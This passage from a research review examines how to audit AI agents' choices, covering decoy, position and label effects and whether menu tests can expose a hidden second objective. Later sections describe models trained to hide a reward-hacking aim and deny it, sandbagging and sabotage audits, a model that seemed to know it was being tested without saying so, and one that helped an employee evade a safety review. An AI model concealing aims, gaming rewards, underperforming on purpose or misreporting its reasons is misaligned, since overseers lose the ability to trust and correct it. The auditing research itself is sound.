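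The pleasure cue made the model both less sensitive to price and more sensitive to quality in only 26 per cent of those combinations. In 62 per cent, only one of the two changed in the expected direction, and in 12 per cent, both changed in the opposite direction. If each had been equally likely to rise or fall, independently of the other, about 25 per cent of the combinations would have matched the theory by chance.

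With either kind of cue, every model was less likely to choose the premium product when its price rose and more likely to when its quality improved, so the choices weren't haphazard. On average, doubling the ratio of the premium product's price to the standard product's price reduced premium choices by 15 percentage points, and doubling the quality ratio increased them by 44 points.

The results were a better fit for another part of the theory, which predicts that recent experience affects whether a shopper sees a purchase as a treat or a necessity. Sun and colleagues put eight example purchases before a question that had no cue of its own. The models chose the premium product 49 per cent of the time when all eight examples were practical and 74 per cent of the time when all eight were for pleasure. Cues also had the most effect on products that were neither clearly practical, like dish soap,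 nor clearly for pleasure, like watercolour paints.

More capable models were not reliably less sensitive to the cues. The largest Gemma 3 model (27 billion parameters) was about three times as sensitive as the smallest (4 billion). In the Qwen 3 family, the two larger models were less sensitive than the two smaller ones. GPT 5.4 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, the commercial models in the study, were more sensitive on average than the largest Qwen 3 model. Step-by-step reasoning did not reduce the cues' effect on the choices of any of the four Qwen 3 models, and significantly increased it for two. With reasoning, the models' sensitivity to price and quality did change as people's does, but consistently only for a cue that made the kind of purchase nearly explicit.

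The comparison with people is indirect, because nobody gave human shoppers the same questions. It is also unclear how much of the shift is a mistake. A user who mentions wanting a treat has expressed a preference, and an agent might reasonably choose better jam in response. Sun and colleagues suggest that models may be inferring users' preferences in this way. A shift caused by the payment cue is harder to justify as a response to preferences, since the user could keep any unspent balance in either case. If the wording of either kind of cue changes at the same time as the menu, an auditor may mistake the effect of the wording for a response to the added option.

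### What training contributes

Itzhak and colleagues tested whether instruction tuning, which trains a model on examples of instructions and suitable responses, strengthens the decoy effect. They compared three models with their instruction-tuned versions, one of which had also gone through RLHF. The table gives the percentage-point change in the target's share of all choices when they added a decoy. A positive number indicates an attraction effect.

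| Model | Training after the first stage | More expensive target | Cheaper target |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 DaVinci | none | −15 | −17 |
| DaVinci-002 | instruction tuning | −13 | −8 |
| DaVinci-003 | instruction tuning and RLHF | −2 | +8 |
| T5 | none | +2 | −15 |
| Flan-T5 | instruction tuning | −18 | +20 |
| Mistral | none | +3 | −5 |
| Mistral-Instruct | instruction tuning | +24 | −3 |

The tuned versions scored higher than the original models in seven of the eight comparisons, but only three of their eight scores were above zero. Tuning therefore usually moved the models toward an attraction effect without necessarily giving them one. Itzhak and colleagues also tested the preference for certain gains over risky ones and the tendency to accept invalid arguments with believable conclusions. Tuning increased both much more consistently.

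The original GPT-3 model almost always chose the last option, which is a simpler explanation for its low scores than a bias against targets. Because the researchers used every order of the options, a model that always chose the last one would choose the target half the time from two options and a third of the time from three. That is a fall of 17 percentage points, almost exactly what they found. Some of the later increase may therefore come from the loss of this bias toward the last option.

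Flan-T5's 18-point fall has a different cause. The model already chose the more expensive target nearly every time, so adding a decoy could hardly increase the target's share. Some decoys cost even more, and the model sometimes chose those instead. This looks like a preference for high prices.

A model's choices can depend on the menu even without instruction tuning. Qwen3.5-4B-Base, whose odds shifted so much when Rajput and colleagues added a label, is not instruction-tuned. Itzhak and colleagues leave open whether the biases they found come from the original training text, tuning, or both. They suggest that the tuning data may contain many similar questions with biased answers.

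If so, the models might be copying people without weighing options as people do. Yechiam and Tarabeih (2026), in *Mimicry Without Understanding*, tested how readily models copy behaviour described in a prompt. They told GPT-4o and Qwen 2.5 about two invented currencies of equal value, Tenits and Tanas. In one version, people had chosen 12 Tenits over 11 Tanas, which doesn't show a preference for Tenits because anyone would choose the larger amount. Yet both models then became more willing to accept a sure payment in Tenits than in Tanas, and the effect was about as large as when people had preferred one currency.

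The models also copied loss aversion reported in paper abstracts, and it made no significant difference whether the reported behaviour came from 43 people or 10,583. After GPT-4o read an abstract reporting strong loss aversion, it gave losses about 1.8 times the weight of gains. After an abstract reporting almost none, it gave them about 1.04 times the weight. Yechiam and Tarabeih argue that scientific papers about a bias can produce the same bias in models.

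That last experiment is less convincing than it seems, because the models were told to use only the information in the abstract. A model that behaved like the people in the abstract may have just been following instructions. The experiments also tested text in a prompt, which may not affect models in the same way as text in training, and none of them involved decoys. The closest test with decoys is the hiring experiment, where the warning described the bias in detail. If a description were enough to produce a bias, the warning should have strengthened the decoy effect, but on average it did not.

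Peng and colleagues have more direct evidence that familiarity with an experiment matters. They ran two tests of the default effect, the tendency to stay with whatever option applies if one does nothing. The first used the original wording of a well-known organ donation experiment. The digital twins showed a strong default effect, while their human counterparts showed no detectable effect. The second test concerned green energy and used altered company names. In that test, people showed a strong effect and the twins did not. Peng and colleagues suggest that the organ donation experiment may appear more often in the model's training data.

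Copying well-known experiments could also explain why the twins showed no attraction effect with newly written products. It explains the hiring results less well, because the effect changed in an orderly way as the researchers moved the decoy across the whole range of qualifications, and GPT-4 is unlikely to have read an example for each position. GPT-4 may have learned a more general habit from human text, such as favouring an option that clearly beats another. A model with that habit would often choose as people do, but as Sun and colleagues point out, similar choices do not show that the process behind them is the same.

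## How much of a shift comes from order, labels and limited attention?

Adding Z to a list of X and Y can change the agent's choice between X and Y for reasons unrelated to Z's qualifications. The other candidates may move down a place, a third label such as "C" appears, the text gets longer, and the agent may leave more details unread. When X and Y are nearly equal, position alone can affect the choice more than most decoys do.

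### A bonus for first place

Suppose an agent scores job candidates X at 50 and Y at 52, adds 5 points for whoever is first on the list, and hires the highest scorer. If X is listed first, the agent hires X by 55 points to 52. Z then applies with a score of 30, and the employer's software puts the newest applicant at the top. Z gets the bonus but still has only 35 points, and X drops back to 50, so the agent now hires Y. Adding Z changed who was hired, even though Z scores too low to be hired in any position. If the software had put Z at the bottom, the agent would still have hired X.

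A bonus for the candidate listed first can reproduce the hiring agent's figures exactly, if the agent follows the Luce rule with values of 3 for X, 5 for Y and 0.2 for Z but multiplies the first candidate's value by 5/3.

| List order | X | Y | Z | X to Y |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X, Y | 0.50 | 0.50 | none | 1 to 1 |
| X, Y, Z | 0.49 | 0.49 | 0.02 | 1 to 1 |
| Z, X, Y | 0.36 | 0.60 | 0.04 | 3 to 5 |

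When Z is at the top of the list, the agent violates regularity as well as IIA. Yet it has a single set of values and a fixed bonus, and it doesn't judge the candidates against one another. If the hiring records left out the order of the list, nobody could tell this from a decoy effect.

### Position effects in shopping and other choices

Cherep, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *A Framework for Studying AI Agent Behavior*, tested 17 models as shopping agents on a simulated website. Each agent had two product pages open in separate tabs and had to put one of the two in the basket. The researchers first used pairs with similar prices and ratings, then pairs with identical ratings, and then those same pairs with identical prices too. The table shows, for four of the models, how many percentage points more or less likely the agent was to choose a product when it viewed that product first.

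| Model | Similar products | Same rating | Same rating and price |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 Nano | +88.8 | +92.0 | +92.7 |
| GPT-5 | +16.7 | −2.1 | −5.1 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | −9.2 | −38.3 | −23.5 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | −2.0 | −10.5 | −47.4 |

GPT-4.1 Nano chose the first product almost regardless of what it was. Gemini 2.5 Pro hardly responded to order until the products had the same rating and price, and then it strongly favoured the second. Most of the 17 models had a significant order effect when the ratings matched, usually in favour of the second product. Among 30 people who chose from the original pairs, the order effect was 4 points and could have been due to chance.

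X and Y are equally qualified, so the last column is the closest match to the hiring example. An effect a quarter the size of Gemini's would move Y from 50 to 60 per cent.

Labels mattered as well as order. When rating and price were the same, a short label such as "This product is a best seller!" raised Claude Sonnet 4's chance of choosing a product by about 56 percentage points on average. If a shop gives that label to only one product per page, adding a third product could change the choice between the first two by taking the label from one of them.

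On larger menus, the favoured position also depends on the model. In a mock shop with eight products in random positions, Claude Sonnet 4, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash favoured different parts of the page. Position still affected their choices when the products were in a plain text list, and telling the models to ignore it did little to reduce the effect.

Position matters much less when one option is clearly right. Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *On the Position Bias of Large Language Models*, gave models exam questions with four answers and moved the correct one through positions A to D. When the models answered directly, the gap between the best and worst positions was 15.3 percentage points for the small Qwen3-1.7B and 3.6 for GPT-5.2. Adding "Let's think step by step" to the prompt cut DeepSeek-V4's gap from 8.1 points to 1.5. A version of DeepSeek-V3.2 that reasons at length before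 answering was almost unaffected by position. These figures are for English, and some models had larger gaps in other languages. GPT-5.2's gap was 20.8 points in Chinese, even with step-by-step reasoning.

Reasoning may help less when the options are equally good. Cherep and colleagues had their agents write out their thinking before each action, and the order effects were still large. Thinking longer can lead an agent to the right answer on an exam question, but there may be no right answer when two products have the same rating and price.

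Recent models also respond to order when a question has no right answer. In *The Assistant's Ideal Self*, Yazan (2026) asked four models which of two qualities, such as honesty or self-understanding, a future update to an AI assistant should improve. The models answered without reasoning first. When the two qualities swapped places, Claude Sonnet 5 and Qwen3.8-27B changed their answers on nearly half of the pairs where they made a clear choice.

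Other 2026 papers found that most models chose about equally often from each position, but this doesn't show that order has no effect. *PerSo* (2026), a test of how well models understand persuasion, found that 12 of 15 models picked the first of two options between 45 and 58 per cent of the time. In *LLM Multi-Agent Systems Are Vulnerable to Herding and Runaway Cascades* (2026), most models spread their choices about evenly across a list, while people favoured the early positions much more. A model could still pick the first option in half the pairs and the second in the other half, yet change every choice when the options swap places.

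The order in which offers arrive can matter more than their order on a list. *Magentic Marketplace* (2025) simulates a market in which agents search for businesses, ask for offers and pay for one. When the researchers varied the order of three identical businesses in the search results, GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash chose each position about equally often. But all the models favoured the first offer they received, choosing it 60 to 100 per cent of the time, and rarely took the third. A new supplier that replies quickly could therefore win a sale without being better than the others, and one that replies slowly might not affect the choice at all.

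### More options or more text?

Order can matter more as the list gets longer. In *Reducing Order Sensitivity in Decision Models*, Liu, Go and colleagues (2026) tested ten decision models, which, like Jev, return a probability for each option on a list. They compared each model's average accuracy with the share of questions it got right in every order they tried. When OpenAI's Decisions API sorted requests into 4 categories, the share it got right in every order was 97.8 per cent of its average accuracy. With 151 categories, that figure was 44.2 per cent.

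The stricter score is harder to meet on the long list. The researchers tried as many orders as there were options, so the model had to answer correctly in all 4 orders on the short list and all 151 on the long one. Some of the drop would therefore have occurred even if the model were no more sensitive to order on long lists.

Errors also build up over several steps. On a web-browsing task, the same comparison for the largest model gave 88.8 per cent at the first step but 53.8 per cent by the fifth. An agent that finds, shortlists and compares suppliers could choose a different supplier if an early list were in a different order.

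Adding options also adds text, so Lin, Seth and colleagues (2026) tried to separate the two effects in *Overwhelmed by Choice*. When they increased the number of options from 5 to 160, accuracy fell in every task. In a separate test, they added up to 7,520 tokens (short pieces of text) of irrelevant material without adding options. Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy rose by about 1 point on average on general-knowledge questions but fell by 6.5 points on medical records. Extra text can therefore reduce accuracy, but it can't explain most of the drop in accuracy from extra options. This is consistent with Rajput and colleagues' finding that Jev's odds hardly moved when they added unrelated questions.

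Lin and colleagues also found that models increasingly chose early options as the list grew. They identified the wrong answer a model was most likely to choose, then inserted the correct answer at different points. The later the correct answer came, the less likely it was to displace the wrong one. A strong new option might therefore change very little at the bottom of a long list but could take most of the choices near the top.

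### Details the agent never reads

An agent that looks up details one at a time may stop before it has seen them all. *AI shopping agents missed better unit prices* (Nordqvist, 2026) describes an experiment by Davood Wadi and Yu Ma of McGill University. They built a simulated shop called Tool-Lab, where eight language models had to request each piece of product information separately. In one test, the models chose coffee, and the researchers sometimes charged them a simulated $10 per request.

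| Goal given to the model | Chose lowest price per weight, free requests | Same, $10 per request |
|---|---|---|
| Vague | 89% | 29% |
| Specific | 94% | 83% |

When the goal was vague and requests carried a charge, the models often didn't check the package weight, so they couldn't work out which coffee was cheapest by weight. The specific goal made clear which details mattered. The charge was artificial, but real agents also face limits, such as search time or the amount of text they can handle.

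Tool-Lab varied the cost of looking rather than the number of products, but a longer menu could have a similar effect. Suppose the hiring agent makes at most four requests. That is enough to check both clinical experience and patient care for two candidates, but checking both for three would take six. If the agent starts with all three candidates' clinical experience, it has only one request left for patient care, and it may hire X, who has the most clinical experience. Adding Z would then help X, even though Z is a decoy for Y.

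In *Magentic Marketplace*, longer lists of search results led to worse purchases. When agents got 100 results instead of 3, the total benefit to customers, minus what they paid, fell by 4 per cent with GPT-4o and 65 per cent with Claude Sonnet 4. Most of the models contacted only a small fraction of the businesses on the longer list. The researchers had told the agents to get the best deal for the customer, and attribute the losses to mistakes, not to conflicting incentives.

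A missing detail can also make an agent look biased towards a seller. *Source Preference in the Wild* (2026) includes the written reasoning of an agent looking for children's clothes under $50. Neither listing showed a price, and the agent chose the one from Walmart partly because it expected Walmart to be cheaper than eBay. In a record of purchases alone, this would look like favouritism. If a longer list leaves less room for prices, adding an option could make the agent look even more biased, even though it is only trying to save the customer money.

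### Shuffling the list

The usual remedy for position effects is to offer the same menu in every order and average the results, as Valkanova and Yordanov did with all six orders of three candidates. If the agent only favours a position, each option benefits equally often. But the number of orders grows quickly, from 6 for three options to 120 for five and more than 3.6 million for ten. At 100 runs per order, a menu of five takes 12,000 runs.

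Researchers can sample orders at random, or use a smaller set in which each option occupies each position once. For three candidates, the orders XYZ, YZX and ZXY do this, but X comes before Y in two of them. Suppose an agent never hires Z and always hires whichever of X and Y it reads first. When X and Y are the only candidates and researchers use both orders, each gets half the choices. Adding Z and using these three orders raises X's share to two-thirds, whereas using all six orders would keep X and Y even.

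Shuffling the options and combining a model's answers across orders improves accuracy on long lists. Lin and colleagues found that this raised accuracy by about 20 percentage points with 160 options.

Developers can also remove order effects from the model itself. In tree attention, the model reads each option with the question but without seeing the other options. Liu and colleagues found that this made decisions independent of order and lowered accuracy by only 1.1 points when they applied it without retraining. The method is less useful for an audit, because preventing an agent from comparing the options could also remove a decoy effect that the auditor wants to measure.

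Labels need shuffling too. In the exam questions that Li and colleagues used, the first answer was always "A", so a preference for "A" would look like a preference for first place. Lin and colleagues reversed the numbering of their options, and the models still favoured the options listed early, which suggests that position was the cause there. Three candidates can be ordered in six ways and labelled A, B and C in six ways, which gives 36 combinations. Five candidates give 14,400.

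Assigning labels at random avoids the need to test every combination. *Toolflation* (2026) simulates a market for software tools, listing them in a new random order for each question and giving each one a random code name. The agents saw the tools' descriptions but not who had made them. Hiding identities in this way could be a mistake in an audit. If the hiring agent favours a particular hospital group, replacing every employer's name with a code would hide the favouritism along with any label effect.

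### Problems that remain after averaging

Averaging over list order can hide differences between agents. Suppose one agent hires Y 70 per cent of the time when Y is listed first and 50 per cent when Y is second, while another hires Y 60 per cent of the time in either order. Both average 60 per cent, but the first agent might favour Y's hospital group only when Y is listed first. An employer whose software always lists applicants in the same order would see the rate for that order, not the average.

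Position effects often depend on what the options are. For Gemini 2.5 Pro, the effect grew from 10.5 to 47.4 points when Cherep and colleagues made the prices of the same products equal. Liu and colleagues estimated their models' general preference for each position and removed it from every answer. This correction should have worked well if a given position gave every option the same boost, but it had little effect.

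Shuffling the candidates also leaves the order inside each CV unchanged. If every CV lists clinical experience before patient care, shuffling won't show whether that order matters. Hämäläinen (2025), in *On Psychology of AI*, gave GPT-4o pairs of job candidates with the same six traits, three good and three bad, in different orders. In 65.5 per cent of pairs the model picked the candidate whose good traits came first, and in 31 per cent it picked the other. When it rated each candidate separately, it usually gave both the same score, but when the scores differed, the candidate whose bad traits came first more often scored higher.

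Averaging can also create a shift by itself. In a variation on the earlier example, the agent still values X at 3, Y at 5 and Z at 0.2, but being listed first multiplies a candidate's value by 10. Without this bonus, the agent would pick X 60 times for every 100 times it picked Y, whatever else was on the menu.

| Menu, averaged over all orders | X | Y | Third entry | X picks per 100 Y picks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
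| X and Y | 46% | 54% | none | 84 |
| X, Y and Z | 40% | 53% | 7% | 76 |
| X, Y and an entry it never picks | 43% | 57% | 0% | 75 |

With two candidates, either X or Y is always first and gets the bonus, which pulls the average towards an even split. Yazan's scores have the same limitation, since conflicting answers in the two orders count as a tie. Adding Z creates orders where neither X nor Y is first. In those orders, the agent chooses between X and Y according to its original values, which moves the average back towards Y.

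The agent follows the Luce rule in each order, but with different values. The average over orders is a mixture of those choices and, like a mixture of two objectives, need not satisfy IIA. With 1,000 runs on each menu, an auditor would probably miss the shift from 84 to 76. With 10,000, the auditor would usually detect it and might wrongly conclude that the agent had a second objective. The earlier example's bonus of 5/3 would cause a much smaller shift, from about 62 to 61.

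The last row is more worrying, because Y's share of all choices rises from 54 to 57 per cent when the third entry is one the agent never picks. Averaging over every order has therefore produced a violation of regularity. Unlike a decoy effect, this gain goes to the candidate the agent already preferred, whether or not the added entry resembles it.

Keeping the list the same length removes most of this problem. If the auditor adds a dummy entry whenever Z is absent, the comparison is between the last two rows of the table (75 and 76). It is hard to find a dummy that has no influence of its own, since even unrelated labels changed Jev's odds. An obviously unqualified applicant might make both X and Y look better, and a line saying "no third applicant" might lead the agent to reason about why there are only two.

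## What does a second objective look like when one is known to be there?

Language models show some preferences that nobody deliberately gave them, such as avoiding dull work. Researchers have also trained models to have secret aims so that others could practise finding them. These are the closest available examples of second objectives, and they show how one might affect an agent's choices and explanations.

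### Preferences nobody asked for

Wang, Lobanova and colleagues (2026), in *AI Revealed Preferences*, gave 20 models from ten providers a long series of choices between two tasks. Each model had to do the tasks it picked, so its choices had consequences. The researchers randomised the order of the two tasks and removed each model's position bias from its scores.

In the first experiment, each model chose between two versions of the same job, one exactly twice as long as the other. Some jobs were tedious, such as sorting words alphabetically or converting temperatures, and others were creative, such as writing crossword clues. Models usually chose the shorter version more often when the job was tedious, even when the tedious and creative jobs needed the same amount of text, so they were not just trying to write less. The difference between tedious and creative jobs was larger for more capable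 models.

In the second experiment, each model chose which of two questions to answer. Most of the questions came from Quora, but the researchers also wrote 20 "leisure" questions to prompt the kind of writing that models produce when they can write about anything. The leisure questions scored highest with nearly every model. Requests for product recommendations and ethical judgements scored badly with all 20 models.

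The researchers also estimated how particular features of a question affected its chances. Their scores imply the following odds against an otherwise similar question:

| Feature of the question | Chance that a model picks it |
|---|---|
| A good answer could be very helpful | 76% |
| An answer carries a high risk of harm | 33% |
| An honest answer would probably be unwelcome | 14% |
| The question is obscene | 7% |

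Developers train models to avoid harmful questions, but not to avoid unwelcome truths. Wang and colleagues call the second behavior covert sycophancy, because the model spares the user's feelings by answering something else.

The third experiment used work tasks from 44 occupations. Models tended to prefer professional, scientific and technical work to real estate, retail and finance, though they agreed with one another less about tasks than they had about questions.

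More capable models also had stronger and more consistent preferences. One sign of inconsistency is a cycle, in which a model picks A over B, B over C and C over A. On the questions, cycles became rarer as capability rose, with a correlation of −0.67. Some of those cycles came from position bias, because a model that always picks the first option will produce cycles when the order is random. Without the most position-biased models, the correlation was −0.60 for questions and −0.25 for work tasks. The work-task correlation could easily be due to chance.

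Wang and colleagues call many of these preferences emergent, because training doesn't obviously explain them. Developers reward models for doing tedious work, for example. But the researchers had no access to the models from before this training, so they couldn't check where the preferences came from. The result for leisure questions may also have a simpler explanation, since a language model helped write those questions and the models in the study generally preferred well-written ones.

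It is also unclear how much these preferences would matter to an employer, because the models were choosing their own work, not acting for someone else. A hiring agent that disliked tedium might stop reading long CVs, which would look like limited attention in the hiring record, but this experiment didn't test anything similar. Wang and colleagues mention that Zhou and Ackerman (2026) tried to get better work out of models by using the models' preferences as an incentive and found no reliable effect.

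### Mistaken beliefs or different values

An agent with the same values as its principal can still make choices the principal would reject if it has the facts wrong. Yamin and colleagues try to distinguish factual errors from differences in values by applying their method to medical diagnosis. Four models estimated the chance that a patient had a given illness and, in a separate conversation, diagnosed it, ruled it out or deferred the decision.

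Suppose a patient has a 30 per cent chance of being ill, and the model must diagnose the illness or rule it out. If it weights a missed illness and a false alarm equally, it should diagnose only when the chance is above 50 per cent. If it weights a missed illness four times as heavily, it should diagnose whenever the chance is above 20 per cent. A model that diagnoses this patient may have overestimated the risk or may give more weight to missed illnesses, and its own estimate of the risk helps distinguish these explanations.

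The costs that Yamin and colleagues fitted to each model's choices matched 61 to 82 per cent of its decisions. When the researchers asked the models what costs they used, the costs they stated matched only 24 to 60 per cent. The comparison slightly favours the fitted costs, because the researchers chose them to suit those decisions. Some models also deferred almost every time, which made their choices easy to fit. Even so, GPT-5 with minimal reasoning had a gap of more than 50 percentage points, which is hard to attribute to the method.

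It is unclear whether these values are stable enough to count as an objective. When the researchers added a probability to the prompt, the models deferred less, as if they now considered deferring worse, even when the probability was the model's own earlier estimate. The models also struggled to adopt values that the researchers gave them. Their decisions usually moved towards those values, but often too far or not far enough, and sometimes they moved the wrong way. An agent like this fails to follow its principal's objective, but it doesn't clearly have a rival one.

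### A taste or an objective?

Brand preferences are a good test case for telling hidden objectives apart from ordinary context effects. In *Incumbent Advantage*, Chu and Hou (2026) asked three commercial models to recommend one of ten skincare products, of which one was from a real brand, such as CeraVe, and nine had invented names. When the products were otherwise identical, the models recommended the real brand in all 670 valid trials.

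A small advantage in rating or price was enough to offset this apparently powerful bias. An invented brand was chosen half the time if its rating was about 0.075 stars higher or its price about 7 per cent lower. The bias was hardest to overcome in Claude Sonnet. With the smallest rating advantage in the experiment, Claude Sonnet chose the invented brand 22 per cent of the time, while GPT-4o-mini chose it 92 per cent of the time.

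The agent's preference for the familiar name is stable, and nobody asked for it. It may still match what the customer wants, since many shoppers would choose that name too if they had nothing else to go on. Even if they wouldn't, the preference costs them only a few per cent of the price. An agent that passed over a much better nurse to favour its own hospital group would give up far more of what its employer wanted, so "objective" would describe its preference better.

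It also matters whether the preference changes once the principal gives more information. Reusens, Goethals and colleagues (2026), in *Would a Large Language Model Pay Extra for a View?*, had models choose hotel rooms for a user who relied on them for every decision. The larger models' choices implied that they would generally pay more for features such as a harbour view than guests had in an earlier study of a Hong Kong hotel. They would pay still more if the user's company was covering the bill, and less if the user was a student on a tight budget. This looks more like a guess about the user, which an agent has to make when its instructions leave something out, than an aim of the model's own.

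Even a weak preference can cause large shifts in choices. Chu and Hou added made-up clinical evidence to the descriptions of some invented brands and left the real brand's description unchanged. The last column, calculated from the result with one rival described this way, shows what would happen under the Luce rule if each description had a fixed value.

| Invented brands citing evidence | Real brand recommended | Expected under the Luce rule |
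|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | |
| 1 | 20% | 20% |
| 3 | 55% | 8% |
| 6 | 75% | 4% |
| 9 | 94% | 3% |

A brand stood out when it was the only one to cite evidence, but once all nine rivals did, the evidence no longer set any of them apart, and the models went back to choosing the real brand, whose name they recognised. A preference that only breaks ties is enough to explain why the real brand recovered as its rivals improved their descriptions, though someone who saw this might suspect a secret deal.

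### Training a model to hide an aim

In 2025, Samuel Marks and colleagues at Anthropic trained a model to have a hidden objective and challenged four teams to find it. In *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism*, Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues (2025) explain how this auditing game worked and rebuild the model using Llama 3.3 70B.

The model's aim was to get high scores from reward models, which score responses during RLHF, even where those scores were mistaken. It first trained on invented documents describing 52 biases that reward models supposedly had, such as giving higher scores to answers that recommended films, urged people to vote or added pointless decimal places. Further training rewarded the model for exploiting the biases, and a final stage taught it not to admit that it was doing so. One of the supposed biases was a heavy penalty for answers that acknowledged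 such flaws, so keeping the secret also served the aim.

Three of the four teams in the auditing game succeeded, according to *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026). The survey *AI Deception* (2025) describes the main methods for such audits. An auditor with access to the training data can search it for the source of a strange habit. In this game, someone who noticed the decimal places could look for documents that mentioned them and find the description of reward models.

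Auditors can also question the model in ways that its training against confessing may not have covered, such as having it write the user's next message or continue a passage about an assistant that behaves oddly. Marks and colleagues found that writing the user's message revealed something about the biases in 1.2 per cent of samples, and continuing the passage did so in 11.4 per cent. Neither method worked on the Llama version.

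The remaining method uses a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks a model's internal activity into features, many of which researchers can match to a topic or concept. In the Llama version, one feature was active when the model recommended a film, urged someone to vote or wrote an unnecessary decimal, and also on the training documents about reward models. This suggests that the model had linked these habits to one another, but the feature is not specific to the aim, because in the original Llama it responded mainly to scientific and technical text.

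A person can play the game only once, because afterwards they know the answer. In Anthropic's *Building and Evaluating Alignment Auditing Agents* (2025), AI agents played it many times, which made it possible to compare methods. A single agent found the hidden aim in 13 per cent of attempts, and pooling the findings of many agents raised this to 42 per cent. Success depended on searching the training data and examining the model's internals.

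Most outside auditors can't search a developer's training data, but *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) suggests they may not always need to. The researchers train one model to describe another's internal activity in words and a second to reconstruct the activity from the description, which pushes the descriptions to be informative. Auditing agents with this tool did better than those without it, and could find the cause of the audited model's behaviour without access to its training data. The descriptions contain invented details, so the researchers look for recurring themes and check them by other means.

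The Llama replication also provides the best evidence on how an aim differs from a set of habits. Sheshadri and colleagues left five of the biases out of the second stage of training, where the model learned to exploit the others, but the finished model exploited those five as well. A version that had only learned to imitate high-scoring answers did not extend its behaviour to them. The finished model had read about all the biases in the documents, so it didn't have to discover the five itself, but it still went beyond what it had practised, as we would expect if it had the aim.

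### Harder cases

*AuditBench* is a collection of 56 models, made by training each of 14 hidden behaviours into a model in four different ways. Some models subtly favour Russia's geopolitical interests when discussing policy, for example, and others give only positive feedback to Anthropic's researchers while treating everyone else normally. An AI agent then investigated the models. It made ten guesses about each one's hidden behaviour and succeeded if any of them was right.

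The agent succeeded 35.5 per cent of the time with ordinary conversation alone. The best tool, which had another model write many varied openings for the target to continue, raised this to 58 per cent. Tools that examined the target's internals helped with some targets but did worse than the best conversational tools. The hardest targets had learned their behaviour from example conversations and then received training that penalised confessions. Success on these averaged 22 per cent, and no tool beat ordinary conversation by more than about 2 points.

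A second objective that developed by accident could be even harder to find. Narrow training of this kind changes a small and fairly legible part of a model, as Sheshadri and colleagues acknowledge, so an accidental objective might leave fainter traces. In *Would this change your answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) studied unexpected behaviour that no one had planted. In one case, the model Gemma misread a piece of code in 26 of 30 attempts, but in only 1 of 30 after the researchers renamed two of the code's parameters from "max" and "min" to "a" and "b".

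Karvonen and colleagues then asked whether three tools for reading a model's internals could help an AI agent predict which edits would change the behaviour. All three had helped in earlier auditing games, but none helped here. The results don't conflict, because predicting the effect of an edit is a different task from uncovering a secret. But they suggest that a tool that finds planted aims may not also explain ordinary behaviour.

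Auditors can also attribute hidden aims to models that have none. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) describes a game in which a team had to identify models trained to underperform on tests. In the first phase, the team accused all three innocent models. In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur* (Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues, 2026), a person working with an AI agent caught three models trained to sabotage Anthropic and cleared two innocent ones. The sabotaging models had not been trained to hide what they did.

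### What the models say about their reasons

The film-choosing agent in *Of Models and Tin Men* openly admitted to overriding its customer, but training can easily remove such admissions, as it did for the model in the auditing game. Before the final stage of training, the Llama version of that model blamed biased reward models when a questioner asked why it had given a probability as odds as well as a percentage. After that stage, it called the habit "simply a way of expressing probabilities that I find helpful". Its confession rate fell to nearly zero, even when the questioner already knew the secret.

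Confessions can be false too. One tool in *AuditBench* alters a model's internal activity to make it more honest, but the altered models often admitted to faults they didn't have. The investigating agent wasted time following these up, and its success rate dropped from 35.5 to 22.3 per cent.

Models that nobody trained to hide anything also give incomplete accounts of themselves. The medical models misreported their own trade-offs. Karvonen and colleagues tested models that reason in writing before they answer, and found many behaviours whose cause was hard to predict from the reasoning. In some of these cases, the reasoning was misleading.

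Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found signs that Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes believed it was being tested without saying so. They can't check this belief directly, but their tool detected it more often in tests than in real use, and less often after they made the tests more realistic. Such awareness could let an agent comply in Suleymanov's laboratory but not in the field.

Behaviour that suggests a hidden agenda can have an innocent cause that is just as invisible. Karvonen and colleagues describe a model that helped an employee secretly get round a safety review, apparently because a line in its instructions told it to be "direct, honest, and bold". They identified this likely cause by changing the prompt and running the model again.

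Self-reports may improve with training. Karvonen and colleagues trained models to predict whether a given edit would change their own answers, and the models improved even on types of prompt they hadn't trained on. Training them to explain their behaviour in their own words had mixed results. For now, an agent's explanation can suggest what to test, but it can't rule out a hidden objective.

### Would a menu test have found these aims?

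None of the 13 set-ups in *AuditBench* offered a model the same options with and without an extra one. Wang and colleagues always offered two tasks at a time, so their results can't show whether a third would have changed the choice. But the planted aims give some idea of the difficulties a menu test would face.

The aim in the auditing game was stable across topics, but it affected what the model wrote more than which option it picked. It also appeared only where one of the biases applied, so a list of nurses might not have triggered it. To expose it with a menu, an auditor would need a fairly good idea of the aim beforehand, because they would have to offer something like a choice between two draft answers, then add a third that ended with a film recommendation.

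Many of the aims in *AuditBench* also depend on who is asking or what the conversation is about. This is a problem for a test based on the two-objective model, which assumes the agent switches between objectives at random while everything else stays the same. Suppose the hiring agent always follows the employer's values when it works for a private hospital, and always follows its own when it works for a public one. Both hospitals value X at three times Y, while the agent's own values are the reverse.

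Whether or not Q applies, the odds are three to one for X at the private hospital and three to one for Y at the public hospital. If each hospital accounts for half the runs, the combined record looks like the earlier mixture, with an even split between X and Y that moves to almost two to one for X when Q applies. But an auditor who ran the menu test for either hospital alone would see steady odds. The two hospitals could discover the problem by comparing whom the agent hired for each of them, without adding anyone to the list.

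## Can choice data alone decide between the explanations?

Choice data can rule out some explanations. For example, if an agent switches at random between fixed objectives, adding an option it hardly ever picks can't greatly change its choices among the original options. But an agent may have a second objective without switching at random, and its choices alone can't show whether an aim belongs to the agent or to its principal.

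### How far a fixed mixture can move

Under the Luce rule, adding option z to a menu S multiplies every old option's probability by the same factor, u(S) / (u(S) + u(z)), where u(S) is the total value of the options in S and u(z) is the value of z. In a fixed mixture of any number of objectives, each objective has its own factor, but all the factors are less than 1 and the weights on the objectives stay the same, so every old option's probability still falls.

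The probabilities still have to add up to 1, so the old options' losses add up to the newcomer's share. Since no loss is negative, no single loss can be larger than that share:

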